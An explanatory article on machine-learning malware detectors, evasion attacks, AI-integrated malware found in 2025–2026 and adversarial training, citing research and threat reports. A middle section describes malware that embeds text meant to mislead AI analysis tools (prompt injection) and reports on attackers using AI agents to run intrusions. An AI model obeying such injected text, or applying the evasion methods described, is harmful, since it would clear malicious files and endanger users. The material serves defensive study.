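# Adversarial training and zero-trust architectures as defences against AI evasion and adaptive malware

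## Malware detectors, evasion and the idea of zero trust

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom or giving an outsider control of a machine. Security products increasingly use machine learning to recognise it, and attackers alter their programs so that the models miss them. Adaptive malware changes its own code or actions in response to the defences or machines it encounters. Two defences against such programs are adversarial training, which is meant to make the model harder to fool, and zero-trust architecture, which is built on the assumption that some malware will get through and restricts what it can reach.

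### How a learned detector works

Traditional antivirus software relies on signatures, which are patterns such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file or the address of a server that attackers use. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that pattern matching is hard to scale and cannot reliably catch new variants. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, cite the security company Kaspersky's count of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025. A learned detector is trained on examples instead, so it can flag a file that matches no signature.

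In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built such a detector from a public collection of 3.2 million files. Their software turns each file into features, or measurable properties: its size, how random its bytes look, the layout of its sections, details of its digital signature, and whether it contains any of 76 telling text patterns. For a Windows program, the result is a list of 2,568 numbers. This numerical representation is the feature space, and the function that produces it, usually written φ, is the feature mapping.

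A model then converts the numbers into a score. The EMBER2024 model consists of decision trees, built one after another over 500 rounds so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. If f is the model and z a program, the detector calls z malicious when its score f(φ(z)) is at least a threshold τ. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* that with a higher threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but also catches less malware.

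Joyce and colleagues trained their model on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless files. This is its clean performance, measured on files that nobody had altered to fool this particular model. The test was also somewhat easy because it excluded ambiguous files. The researchers labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flagged it and harmless if none did, and they discarded the rest.

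### Static analysis, sandboxes and endpoint detection

The EMBER2024 detector uses static analysis, which means it reads a file without running it. This is fast and safe, but a malware author can compress or scramble the contents to leave little to read. A sandbox is an isolated machine that runs the program and records what it does. This makes malware harder to hide, though some malware checks for a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds one. Endpoint detection watches programs on the user's own computer and reports or stops suspicious activity. The program is already running by then, so detection limits an infection rather than preventing it.

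Products apply these methods in sequence. Kaya and colleagues describe a typical order of blocklists and signatures, then static models, then behavioural detection for files that are still unresolved. Sandboxes mostly supply training data, because running every file in one would delay the user too long.

The later stages of detection stop much of the malware that file scanning misses. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 recent malware samples. With an internet connection, file scans caught an average of 96.8% of the samples. When the testers ran the samples that the scans had missed, average protection rose to 99.79%.

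Kaya and colleagues found much lower detection rates. They took three behavioural models from the research literature that caught about 95% of malware in sandbox tests, at a false positive rate of 1%. On recordings from real computers, the best of these sandbox-trained models caught about 17%. Training on recordings from real computers raised that to about 49%. The recordings date from 2018 and cover only 900 malicious programs, and research models are not commercial products. The main difference from the AV-Comparatives laboratory test, however, is that all 900 programs had already passed a vendor's earlier checks, whereas AV-Comparatives used malware that was common at the time. The harder samples alone lowered the sandbox-trained models' detection rate from 95% to about 60%, and Kaya and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to programs that behave differently from one machine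 to the next. Anyone who alters malware to get past the first checks is trying to produce programs like these, so the lower figures are more relevant to evasion.

### Why false alarms bind the defender

The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that a detector calls malicious. Because nearly every file is harmless, even a low rate produces many false alarms. If an organisation's computers handle one million harmless files a day, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 1,000 false alarms daily. At 1%, the rate at which researchers often report results, it raises 10,000.

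How far an alert can be trusted also depends on how rare malware is. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), an evaluation of commercial detectors, assumes that a detector on one computer scans 50,000 files in its first year, of which 580 (1.16%) are malicious and 49,420 are harmless. With the EMBER2024 figures, the detector would catch about 548 of the malicious files and raise about 494 false alarms, so nearly half of its alerts would be wrong.

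Joyce and colleagues therefore note that many tasks need false positive rates below 0.1%, and Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, put the requirement at 0.01% or lower. Detectors catch less malware under stricter limits. At a rate of 0.001%, earlier methods caught an expected 69% of the malware in a large industry dataset, and the best model that Nguyen and colleagues tried caught 80%. In interviews for *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), maintainers of the main Python package repository asked for a false positive rate of effectively zero.

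Holt and Raff (2024), in *Malware Bytes*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency, trace this pressure to the home users who were the first market for antivirus software and who abandon a product that keeps interrupting them. In their own team's first field trial, users complained that the tool labelled everything as malware and no longer wanted it. All the harmless training files had come from a clean installation of Windows, so the model had learned to recognise harmless files by Microsoft's copyright notice. An investigator who already suspects an infection, however, will accept many false alarms to avoid missing it.

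Commercial products still raise false alarms. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reports that Microsoft Defender marked ordinary Google links as malware in September 2026. In its March test, AV-Comparatives counted between 2 and 54 false alarms per product and lowered the awards of products that raised too many. The two products with the highest protection rate, 99.98%, missed the top award because each raised 19 false alarms.

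Attackers benefit when altered malware and harmless files both score just under the detection threshold, because the vendor cannot lower the threshold to catch the malware without also flagging the harmless files.

### Evasion attacks and working programs

An evasion attack changes a malicious program so that a detector classifies it as harmless, without changing what the program does. The altered program is an adversarial example, which is any input deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies it. In the notation above, the attacker starts from a program z with f(φ(z)) ≥ τ and looks for a program z′ that behaves the same way but has f(φ(z′)) < τ.

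Researchers first found adversarial examples in image recognition, where the numbers are the brightness values of pixels, so any permitted change to them yields another picture. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which for malware is the set of real, working programs. Unlike with images, the mapping from programs to numbers has no general inverse, because different programs can share one list of numbers and many lists match no program.

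An attack that only changes a detector's numerical features may pose no threat, because there may be no working malware with those features. For example, some detectors use the proportion of each byte value in a file as features. Adding text to the file raises some proportions and lowers others, so no edit changes one number alone. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features. In Android detectors, a typical feature records whether an app contains a certain permission or system call. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *REPLICANT* that switching such a feature from 0 to 1 means adding the corresponding code, while switching it from 1 to 0 may mean removing a part that the malware needs.

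Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack:

1. The changes must be available to the attacker. Someone who has only the finished program, without its source code, can add to it far more easily than remove from it. The collection of changes that an attacker can make without breaking the program is the capability set.
2. The program must keep its behaviour. No general procedure can prove that two programs behave identically, so researchers run both through a set of tests and compare the results.
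3. The result must be plausible, which means that a human analyst who inspects it should find nothing odd.
4. The changes must survive preprocessing. A security product may strip out unused code or unused permissions before the model sees the file, and an attack that depends on them then fails.

The same researchers report that several earlier attacks on malware detectors fail at least one of these tests. They designed their own attack to pass all four. In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, it evaded both a well-known detector and a variant built to resist evasion, and it needed only minutes per app. Ruling out unrealistic attacks therefore does not make evasion rare.

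An attacker who alters malware to evade a detector does not have to keep the change small. In image recognition, researchers usually limit how far the attacker may change the pixel values, because a person must still see the same picture. Gimenez and colleagues observe that the victim of malware never looks at its bytes, so an attacker can make a file much larger with little downside. This matters for defence because many mathematical guarantees of robustness cover only small changes.

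### What the attacker knows, and how researchers count success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, sometimes just the verdict "malicious" or "harmless". Attacks outside the laboratory are usually black-box because vendors keep their models private. White-box tests are still useful to vendors. McFadden and colleagues argue that a defender has complete access to its own model and should test it against the strongest realistic attacker.

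The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of initially detected malware samples that escape detection after being altered. If a detector catches 900 of 1,000 samples and 450 of those 900 escape once altered, the attack success rate is 50%. The 100 samples that the detector initially missed do not count. The rate depends heavily on the capability set and on how often the attacker may query the detector, so results from different experiments are seldom directly comparable.

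### Ageing models and corrupted training data

A detector also loses accuracy over time without anyone attacking it, as new malware and new harmless software differ from its training data. This is called concept drift. Joyce and colleagues saw little of it over 12 weeks, except with malware from families that were absent from the training data. They used a score that combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. Both tests used the same harmless files.

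Retraining is the obvious remedy for drift, but it takes time and money, and Jurečková and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit the outdated model in the meantime. Drift and evasion also overlap, because malware authors keep changing their programs partly to escape detection.

Retraining carries a risk of poisoning, which means corrupting a model by planting bad or mislabelled samples in its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats poisoning and evasion as separate classes of attack. Malware detectors are exposed to poisoning because vendors collect files from customers' machines and public repositories, to which attackers can contribute.

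### The Cylance bypass of 2019

The best-known evasion of a commercial product dates from July 2019, when Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, found that the model in Cylance's AI-based antivirus strongly favoured files resembling a particular video game. SC Media suggested that Cylance had whitelisted the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms. The researchers added harmless material to malicious files without rewriting them, and the product accepted all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance disputed the label "universal bypass" and put the success rate at 50% in its own tests. Within three days it issued a patch that added checks for tampering, strengthened the model against features with too much weight and removed the features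 that were easiest to manipulate. In its public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), CERT Coordination Center agreed that the patch should stop the specific attack but judged that the remaining features almost certainly allowed others. It expected no easy solution and advised customers to add further layers of defence around the product.

### Two answers

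A defender can respond to this by making the detector harder to fool or by limiting what undetected malware can reach. The main way to make a detector harder to fool is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples that are regenerated as the model changes. A zero-trust architecture limits what malware can reach, because no user, device or program gains access merely by being inside the network. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* places protection around individual resources, such as a service or an account, rather than around network segments. Malware that evades the detector on a laptop therefore still needs permission to reach a file server on the same network.

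## AI-integrated malware found in the wild, 2025 and 2026

Some attackers now use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini, to write malware. A few have also built malware that can query such a model while running. "Adaptive" can mean four things here, and each makes a different stage of detection harder.

### Four meanings of "adaptive"

The oldest meaning of "adaptive malware" is code that changes its appearance. Its author produces many versions that do the same thing with different bytes, so a signature for one version misses the next. Malware authors did this long before language models existed, but a model makes new versions easier to produce. It can also write decoy code, which looks harmless, does nothing useful and surrounds the malicious part. In the May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks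 hackers, reported two malware families with such decoys, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. Hackers with suspected links to Russia used them against Ukrainian organisations. LONGSTREAM's decoy code includes 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

Decoys make static analysis harder, including for learned models, because they give the file features that are common in harmless software, much as added harmless material did against Cylance in 2019. But CANFAIL still contains comments, apparently from the language model, that identify certain blocks of code as unused. An analyst would notice them immediately, and a product that strips out unused code would discard the decoys before scoring the file. CANFAIL therefore does badly on two of the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for a realistic attack, plausibility and survival of preprocessing. Hackers used it anyway, perhaps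 because they did not expect an analyst to examine it.

"Adaptive" can also mean that malware rewrites itself on the victim's computer without further work by its author. In June 2025, Google found the best-known example, PROMPTFLUX, a program that installs other malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes a version that has Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour to evade antivirus software. This makes it harder to detect with signatures or with static models that have learned only from earlier versions. However, each new version must still carry the same payload, Gemini access key and rewriting routine, which a detector can look for.

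PROMPTFLUX is also adaptive only in a weak sense. It changes on a schedule, and nothing in Google's description suggests that it finds out whether a new version has escaped detection. An attacker who can query a detector, by contrast, can keep only the changes that lower the detection score.

A third kind of malware obtains instructions from a language model while it runs, without changing its own code. PROMPTSTEAL, which searches computers for documents, sends a plain-language description of a task to an online model and runs the commands it returns. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers HONESTCUE, which receives source code from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory without saving that part of the malware as a file on the disk.

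Google's team believes HONESTCUE was designed to undermine static analysis and network-based detection. When a static model scans the file, the harmful code has not yet arrived, and the requests for it look like ordinary programming questions. The network traffic goes to a well-known service that many businesses use. Sandboxes may also struggle, since the language model's answers can differ between runs and a machine without an internet connection receives none. Endpoint detection is easier because the commands must eventually run on the monitored computer. The malware also depends on the outside service, so it can fail if the provider closes the attacker's account or an organisation blocks the connection on machines that do not need it.

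Finally, an AI agent may run the malware. An agent is a model that chooses an action towards a goal, observes the result and chooses again. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET first identified, contains a module that works this way. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the module repeatedly sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's screen, then converts the replies into taps and swipes. The operators can replace the access keys while the malware is running, so closing one account does not stop it permanently.

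An agent can also direct an intrusion from outside, using ordinary administration and security tools. A static model may then have no new malicious file to score. Endpoint detection has to recognise the misuse of legitimate programs, and the people who answer its alerts have less time to act.

### What Google has seen in use

Google's November 2025 report listed five malware families that used AI in novel ways and described three of them as in use by attackers. Google's February and May 2026 reports added other families.

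| Malware | Use of AI | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead AI analysis tools | In use, November 2025 |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Obtains commands from an online model | In use, November 2025 |
| QUIETVAULT | Searches for secrets with AI tools that the victim has installed | In use, November 2025 |
| PROMPTFLUX | Has a model rewrite its code | Experimental, November 2025 |
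| PROMPTLOCK | Obtains ransomware scripts from a model while running | Proof of concept, November 2025 |
| HONESTCUE | Obtains source code from a model while running | Probably a proof of concept, February 2026 |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Contain AI-written decoy code | In use against Ukrainian organisations, May 2026 |
| PROMPTSPY | Lets a model operate the victim's phone | Absent from Google's app store, May 2026 |

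PROMPTSTEAL is the most significant entry because Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. APT28 disguised it as an image-generation program and deployed it against Ukraine. It was the first malware that Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The model only wrote short Windows commands to collect system information and copy documents, which a competent programmer could have put in the file from the start. PROMPTSTEAL ran these commands without checking them. Leaving them out of the file helped the attacker mainly by making its contents less suspicious.

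QUIETVAULT steals developers' login tokens, then uses AI tools already on the machine to look for more. Cutting off the attacker's own access to a model or banning unfamiliar AI services would therefore not hinder it.

Google judged that PROMPTFLUX, despite its hourly rewriting, could not yet compromise a device or network. Its author had switched off some unfinished features, including a self-update function. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware.

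HONESTCUE was at a similar stage. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a single user had uploaded many samples, with small successive changes, to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. The team attributes the malware to one person or a small group with limited technical sophistication, and suspects that the user was testing the samples against antivirus software. If so, a person was operating the feedback loop between malware and detector.

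In the same February report, Google said it had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI. By May it was describing a transition to industrial-scale use. Much of its evidence concerned supporting work rather than the malware itself, such as finding software vulnerabilities, researching victims and obtaining cheap access to models. Google Threat Intelligence Group still found that research and troubleshooting were attackers' most common uses of language models.

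### How often AI-linked malware reaches real computers

In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how common these malware families are. The researchers started with 405 files from the company's own sandbox, VirusTotal and published research, then searched the records of computers running the company's endpoint product for exact copies. They found copies of 12 of the 405 files, or 3%.

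The collection included any file that used AI to work or spread, or that merely presented itself as AI-related, such as cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Most of the files that never appeared on a customer's computer were demonstrations by researchers, samples that security teams had submitted to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with AI branding. Some of the demonstrations could attack only the machine they ran on or a private network, and some ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody could collect it.

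The 12 files belong to five families. Eight are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several research teams believe a language model helped to write. (Unit 42 gives the number as seven in its text, but it lists eight samples, and the total of 12 requires eight.) Unit 42 sees the pace of development, seven builds in six days in January 2025, as a sign of AI assistance. This is weak evidence, since a programmer can easily compile several versions in a day without AI.

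The most widespread file was a fake recipe application, which reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Its valid digital signature initially kept static detection from flagging it. The endpoint product then detected that the signer was rare among the organisation's computers and that the file's contents looked almost random, a sign of compression or encryption. The final verdict came from a sandbox run, and Unit 42 reports that the program never ran successfully on a protected computer. The company credits behavioural analytics, but a rare signer and random-looking contents are properties of the file and its signature, so a static model can use both.

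### Does AI change how malware runs?

Unit 42 concludes from these results that AI changes how malware authors write code but not how the code executes, so existing defences catch it. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells those defences. The conclusion may still be right, but the evidence for it has several gaps.

One is timing, since the endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025 and the study came out more than a year later. Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025 and HONESTCUE that September, so the records end just as malware that queries a model was starting to appear. If attackers first released any of the 405 files after June 2025, the records could not include them.

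The search also relied on exact fingerprints, which match only exact copies, and malware that changes its appearance produces a new fingerprint with every version. The search could have found one of the 405 files running without an alert, but not an altered copy or AI-linked malware that nobody had yet recognised as such. Somebody had also already found and submitted these files, which favours malware that is easy to catch. The company's telemetry therefore cannot be used to count what its products missed. It also does not show that about 97% of the samples exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, because attackers may have used them against organisations that are not customers.

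The number of detections is also small. A product that misses a share m of such malware has a (1 − m)^12 chance of catching 12 independent samples in a row. When m is 22%, that chance is still about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard 12 detections out of 12 do not rule out a miss rate of 22%. The FunkSec versions share one codebase and are hardly independent. Counting five families instead of 12 files raises the miss rate that cannot be ruled out to 45%.

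Whether the conclusion holds also depends on the kind of malware. As Unit 42 describes them, none of the 12 files queries a model while running. AI may have helped write the FunkSec files, and it was part of the recipe application's branding. A finished program runs the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so the conclusion is true of these files almost by definition. It is false for PROMPTSTEAL, HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY, because a model supplies part of their instructions while they run.

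A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. Whatever a model supplies, the malware still has to open files, start processes or contact a server, and endpoint detection watches for those actions. Unit 42's 12 files don't show how reliably endpoint detection would catch those actions when a model chooses the commands. Kaya and colleagues found low detection rates for ordinary malware on real computers, which is a reason for caution.

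### Text written to mislead AI analysis tools

Defenders use language models too. An analysis tool may extract the readable text from a suspicious file and pass it to a model, which gives a verdict on the file or explains its code to an analyst. Because the model receives the attacker's text together with the analyst's question, it may follow any of that text that resembles an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and malware authors have started to try it.

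*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, traces the technique across 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a simple script that gives an outsider control of a computer. It includes a short comment, addressed to AI tools, that passes the script off as something harmless. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors.

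This is an evasion attack, but it needs far less skill than one against a numerical model. The attacker does not have to know the features or query the detector, and can copy the text from someone else's malware.

The results are inconsistent, however. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This figure counts test runs rather than samples, so it is not an attack success rate. But a tool that can be steered in about a third of runs is too unreliable to make the final decision on whether a file is safe. If a model's verdict can close an alert automatically, an attacker with many slightly different files needs only one favourable run.

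Fetterman recommends that defenders keep their AI tools but build them to treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. Only the analyst decides what question such a tool answers. If a file contains a sentence claiming that the file is harmless, that claim is somewhat suspicious, since few harmless programs have a reason to include one for a malware scanner to read. Talos already searches for this kind of text to find new samples.

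Fetterman adds that the text must be in plain language to work and is therefore always detectable. But many legitimate software projects now contain instructions for AI coding assistants, so a rule that flagged every file with text for an AI model would raise false alarms. The detector has to distinguish instructions about how to write code from instructions about what verdict to give.

Developers could also use adversarial training, inserting misleading text into known malware and training the model to give the same verdict as before. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions a Google DeepMind framework that tests general-purpose models by automatically attacking them with injected instructions, but it gives no results for training a malware-analysis tool to resist such text. Fetterman's remedy has the advantage of changing how the tool is built, so it does not depend on whether the training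 examples resemble the next attacker's wording.

### From AI in the malware to AI behind the keyboard

Unit 42's malware study was reassuring, but its head, Sam Rubin, has given journalists a far more alarming assessment. In CyberScoop's *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, he describes AI as a "generational shift in cybersecurity" that favours attackers. Rubin cited a current investigation in which an attacker with an AI agent system exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses at one customer in under ten hours. He estimated that the same work would once have taken at least ten days.

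The two assessments are compatible because the malware study counted files, and an agent that directs an intrusion with standard tools may add none to that count. Both assessments also suit the commercial interests of a company that sells existing and new protection.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil et al., 2026) describes an attacker who used autonomous agents to breach a company's network within hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google's September findings included a mass theft of login credentials, which an attacker used agents to plan, build and carry out in less than six hours. ITPro also reports that a hacking group linked to China ran a language model on cloud systems it had compromised. An attacker who does this no longer depends on a commercial provider, which removes one of the weaknesses of malware that queries a model.

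Speed and wide reach do not guarantee that an attack succeeds. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign* describes an attacker who tried to exploit more than 460 targets, working partly autonomously and partly manually. When the first attempts failed, the agent adapted by searching for other known vulnerabilities and moving on to more valuable ones. Unit 42 could confirm only three successful exploits, although the true number may be higher.

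CyberScoop also quotes Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42 as saying that attackers were using AI in every stage of an attack but still "piece by piece", and that fully agent-run attacks were yet to come. That forecast was partly out of date by November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited flaws that already had patches, without human input. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) found that agents automated intrusions across several platforms with standard tools, but left distinctive traces that defenders can look for.

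Malware that autonomously defeats learned detectors is still mostly a forecast. It would have to test new versions of itself against a detector and keep those that pass, and Google's reports from November 2025 to May 2026 describe no malware that does this. The closest case is HONESTCUE, whose suspected testing was done by a person. An AI-driven worm that chooses its own route through a network has also appeared only in a laboratory experiment, on 33 machines.

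## Adversarial training, shown on Windows program files

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly attack the current model and train it on the altered files with their correct labels. The method comes from image recognition, where altered examples are easy to make. Windows programs are harder to alter because they still have to run afterwards.

### The min-max formula

Ordinary training searches for the model settings that give the smallest average error on labelled examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote an attacker into this goal:

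min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a file in numerical form, and y is its correct label. The Greek letter θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer moves further from the correct label. δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, which for malware is the capability set. E means the average over all examples.

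The inner step, "max", is an evasion attack. It holds the model fixed and searches for the allowed change to each example that produces the largest loss. The outer step, "min", adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered examples. If the loss stays small even after the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model on that example. This guarantee holds only if the inner step finds the worst change and the attacker stays within S, and developers of malware detectors can rarely be sure of either.

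A model trained only on altered files may get worse at recognising ordinary ones, so developers usually mix the two. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, minimise λ × (worst-case loss) + (1 − λ) × (ordinary loss). The usual value of λ is 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of the features it finds in a program and flags any score of 1 or more. A malware sample scores 2.0. The attacker can add two features that are common in harmless software, with weights of −0.6 and −0.5. Adding only one lowers the score to 1.4 or 1.5, so the detector still flags the sample. Adding both lowers it to 0.9, so the detector misses it. The inner step picks adding both as the worst allowed change.

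In the outer step, retraining shrinks the two weights to −0.2 each. The altered sample now scores 1.6, and the detector catches it. But a harmless program also has these two features, along with one suspicious feature weighted 1.5. Retraining raises its score from 0.4 to 1.1, and the detector raises a false alarm.

| Program | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, unaltered | 2.0 (caught) | 2.0 (caught) |
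| Malware with the two added features | 0.9 (missed) | 1.6 (caught) |
| Harmless program with the same two features | 0.4 (cleared) | 1.1 (false alarm) |

The two features were useful evidence that a program was harmless. Because an attacker can fake them, the retrained detector relies on them less, and honest programs lose the benefit. (Some detectors have no negative weights at all, so added features cannot lower the score.)

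The developer could raise the threshold to 1.2. The detector would then clear the harmless program and still catch the altered malware, but it would miss any ordinary malware with a score of 1.1. Researchers usually set the threshold to keep the false positive rate constant, so the drawback of adversarial training appears in their results as a lower detection rate for ordinary malware.

### Projected gradient descent

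With two features, a developer can try every combination. A real model has thousands or millions of inputs, so the inner step needs a faster search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient, ∇L, shows for each number in the input whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. PGD keeps only this direction (the sign) and moves every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The result may lie outside the allowed set, so the projection, Π, moves it to the nearest allowed point. The search then calculates a new gradient and repeats the update. (The method climbs the loss, despite its name, because mathematicians treat this as descending the negative of the loss.)

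A quicker attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single large step. Training with it requires much less computation, but Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *RoMA* that the resulting models remain vulnerable to attacks that take many steps.

PGD can find a damaging change but miss the worst one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that resists PGD would resist any other attack that uses only gradients. Their hardened model for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than 89% under the strongest attacks they tried, while their model for small colour photographs kept only 46%.

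### Why program bytes need a different search

Raising a byte in a program by one may turn an instruction into a different one, because neighbouring byte values can have unrelated meanings, unlike neighbouring levels of brightness in an image. Inserting bytes carelessly can also stop a program from starting. As Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) explain in *EXE-Bench*, a Windows program begins with headers that the operating system uses to find each section of code and data, and a careless insertion makes the locations in those headers wrong.

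PGD also produces fractional values, but bytes must be whole numbers. Researchers work around this by using the model's own representation of the file. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, first converts each byte into a list of eight numbers. The attack takes its gradient step on these numbers, then substitutes the valid byte whose list is closest to the result, changing only bytes that do not affect how the program runs. This substitution can undo some of the gain from the gradient step, and each new byte changes the gradients of the others, so the attack may need many repetitions.

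Sun and colleagues applied the adapted search to a version of MalConv that attributes malware to hacking groups, and its accuracy fell from over 90% to below 2%. After their own form of adversarial training, which takes single steps from alteration patterns learned on earlier samples, accuracy under PGD stayed above 80%. However, attribution is a different task from detection, and the results do not include a false positive rate.

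Attacks that rewrite a program's code need an even slower method. Working instructions cannot be generated directly from the gradient, so a tool generates rewrites that preserve the program's behaviour and keeps those that move the model's score in the attacker's favour. This can take hours for a large program.

### One round of training

The training loop of Lucas and colleagues shows how these parts fit together. One round goes as follows:

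1. The training software assembles a batch of eight files. Four are originals, and the other four go to an attack tool.
2. The tool loads the model's current weights and alters the four files to push their scores towards the wrong answer. It stops after a set number of passes, and the altered files enter the batch whether or not they fool the model.
3. Every file keeps its true label, so altered malware still counts as malicious.
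4. The software calculates the loss on all eight files and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it.
5. The next round begins with the adjusted model. An alteration that worked before may now fail, so the tool has to find another.

The last step distinguishes full adversarial training from a procedure that needs less computation but often has the same name. In that procedure, developers attack the original model, add the altered samples to the training data and retrain once. The retrained model learns to recognise the alterations that fooled the original, but an attacker can look for new ones.

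Jurečková and colleagues compared a single retraining with repeated cycles of attack and retraining on three families of Windows malware, using a separate detector for each family. For DCRat, the share of altered samples that escaped detection fell only from 96% to 90% after one retraining, but reached zero after repeated cycles. For Strab, it fell from 77% to 45% after one retraining and to 2% after repeated cycles. For Mokes, one retraining was nearly enough, cutting the share from 96% to 6%.

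The difference between one round and several is large, but the near-perfect final figures are less reliable. The percentages imply only about 50 malicious test files per family, and a detector that misses 5% of altered samples would catch 50 in a row about 8% of the time. The researchers also used the same attack tool for training and testing. The test had too few harmless files to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, let alone the lower rates that products need.

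### The 2023 experiment on raw-byte detectors

Lucas and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, using 278,316 Windows programs that first appeared in 2020, roughly half of them malicious. They counted a file as malicious if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. Their main detector was MalConv, which reads up to two megabytes of a file. They repeated part of the work on AvastNet, a similar network that reads 512 kilobytes, and saw the same trends.

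The researchers trained and tested against three classes of white-box attack. One adds bytes at the end of the file, where they never run. Another replaces instructions in place with equivalent ones. The third moves blocks of code elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. In each test, every attack altered the same 100 malicious files, which the original detector had recognised with high confidence, and had up to 200 passes per file. The researchers repeated the test five times. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

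Computing time was the main obstacle. An in-place attack at full strength averaged 4,424 seconds per file, and one pass through the training data required about 220,000 altered files, which would have taken a single processor about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues limited each attack to between one and ten passes during training, removed inefficiencies from the attack code and ran more than 140 copies in parallel on 13 servers. One pass through the data then took between one and ten days.

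The table below gives the attack's success rates against the original MalConv, a model trained on random alterations of the same type, and the best model trained on the attack itself. The last column shows how much ordinary malware the detectors trained on the attack caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The original MalConv caught 96.1%.

| Attack class | Original | Random alterations | Adversarial training, best case | Ordinary malware caught |
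|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved code | 90% | 78% | 5% | 94.8% |
| Replaced instructions | 26% | 26% | 6% | 95.4% |
| Added bytes | 84% | 79% | 30% | 90.1% |

Training on randomly altered programs barely helped, although similar data augmentation works well in image recognition, where developers crop or rotate training pictures to make a model less sensitive to such changes. This is probably because random changes to a program rarely fool a detector, so the model has little to learn from them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested how often added bytes fool MalConv, using 1,000 malicious files that it detects. Adding up to 100 kilobytes of random bytes never produced an evasion, and adding bytes from harmless files did so at most 1% of the time, whereas padding chosen with the model's own gradients worked.

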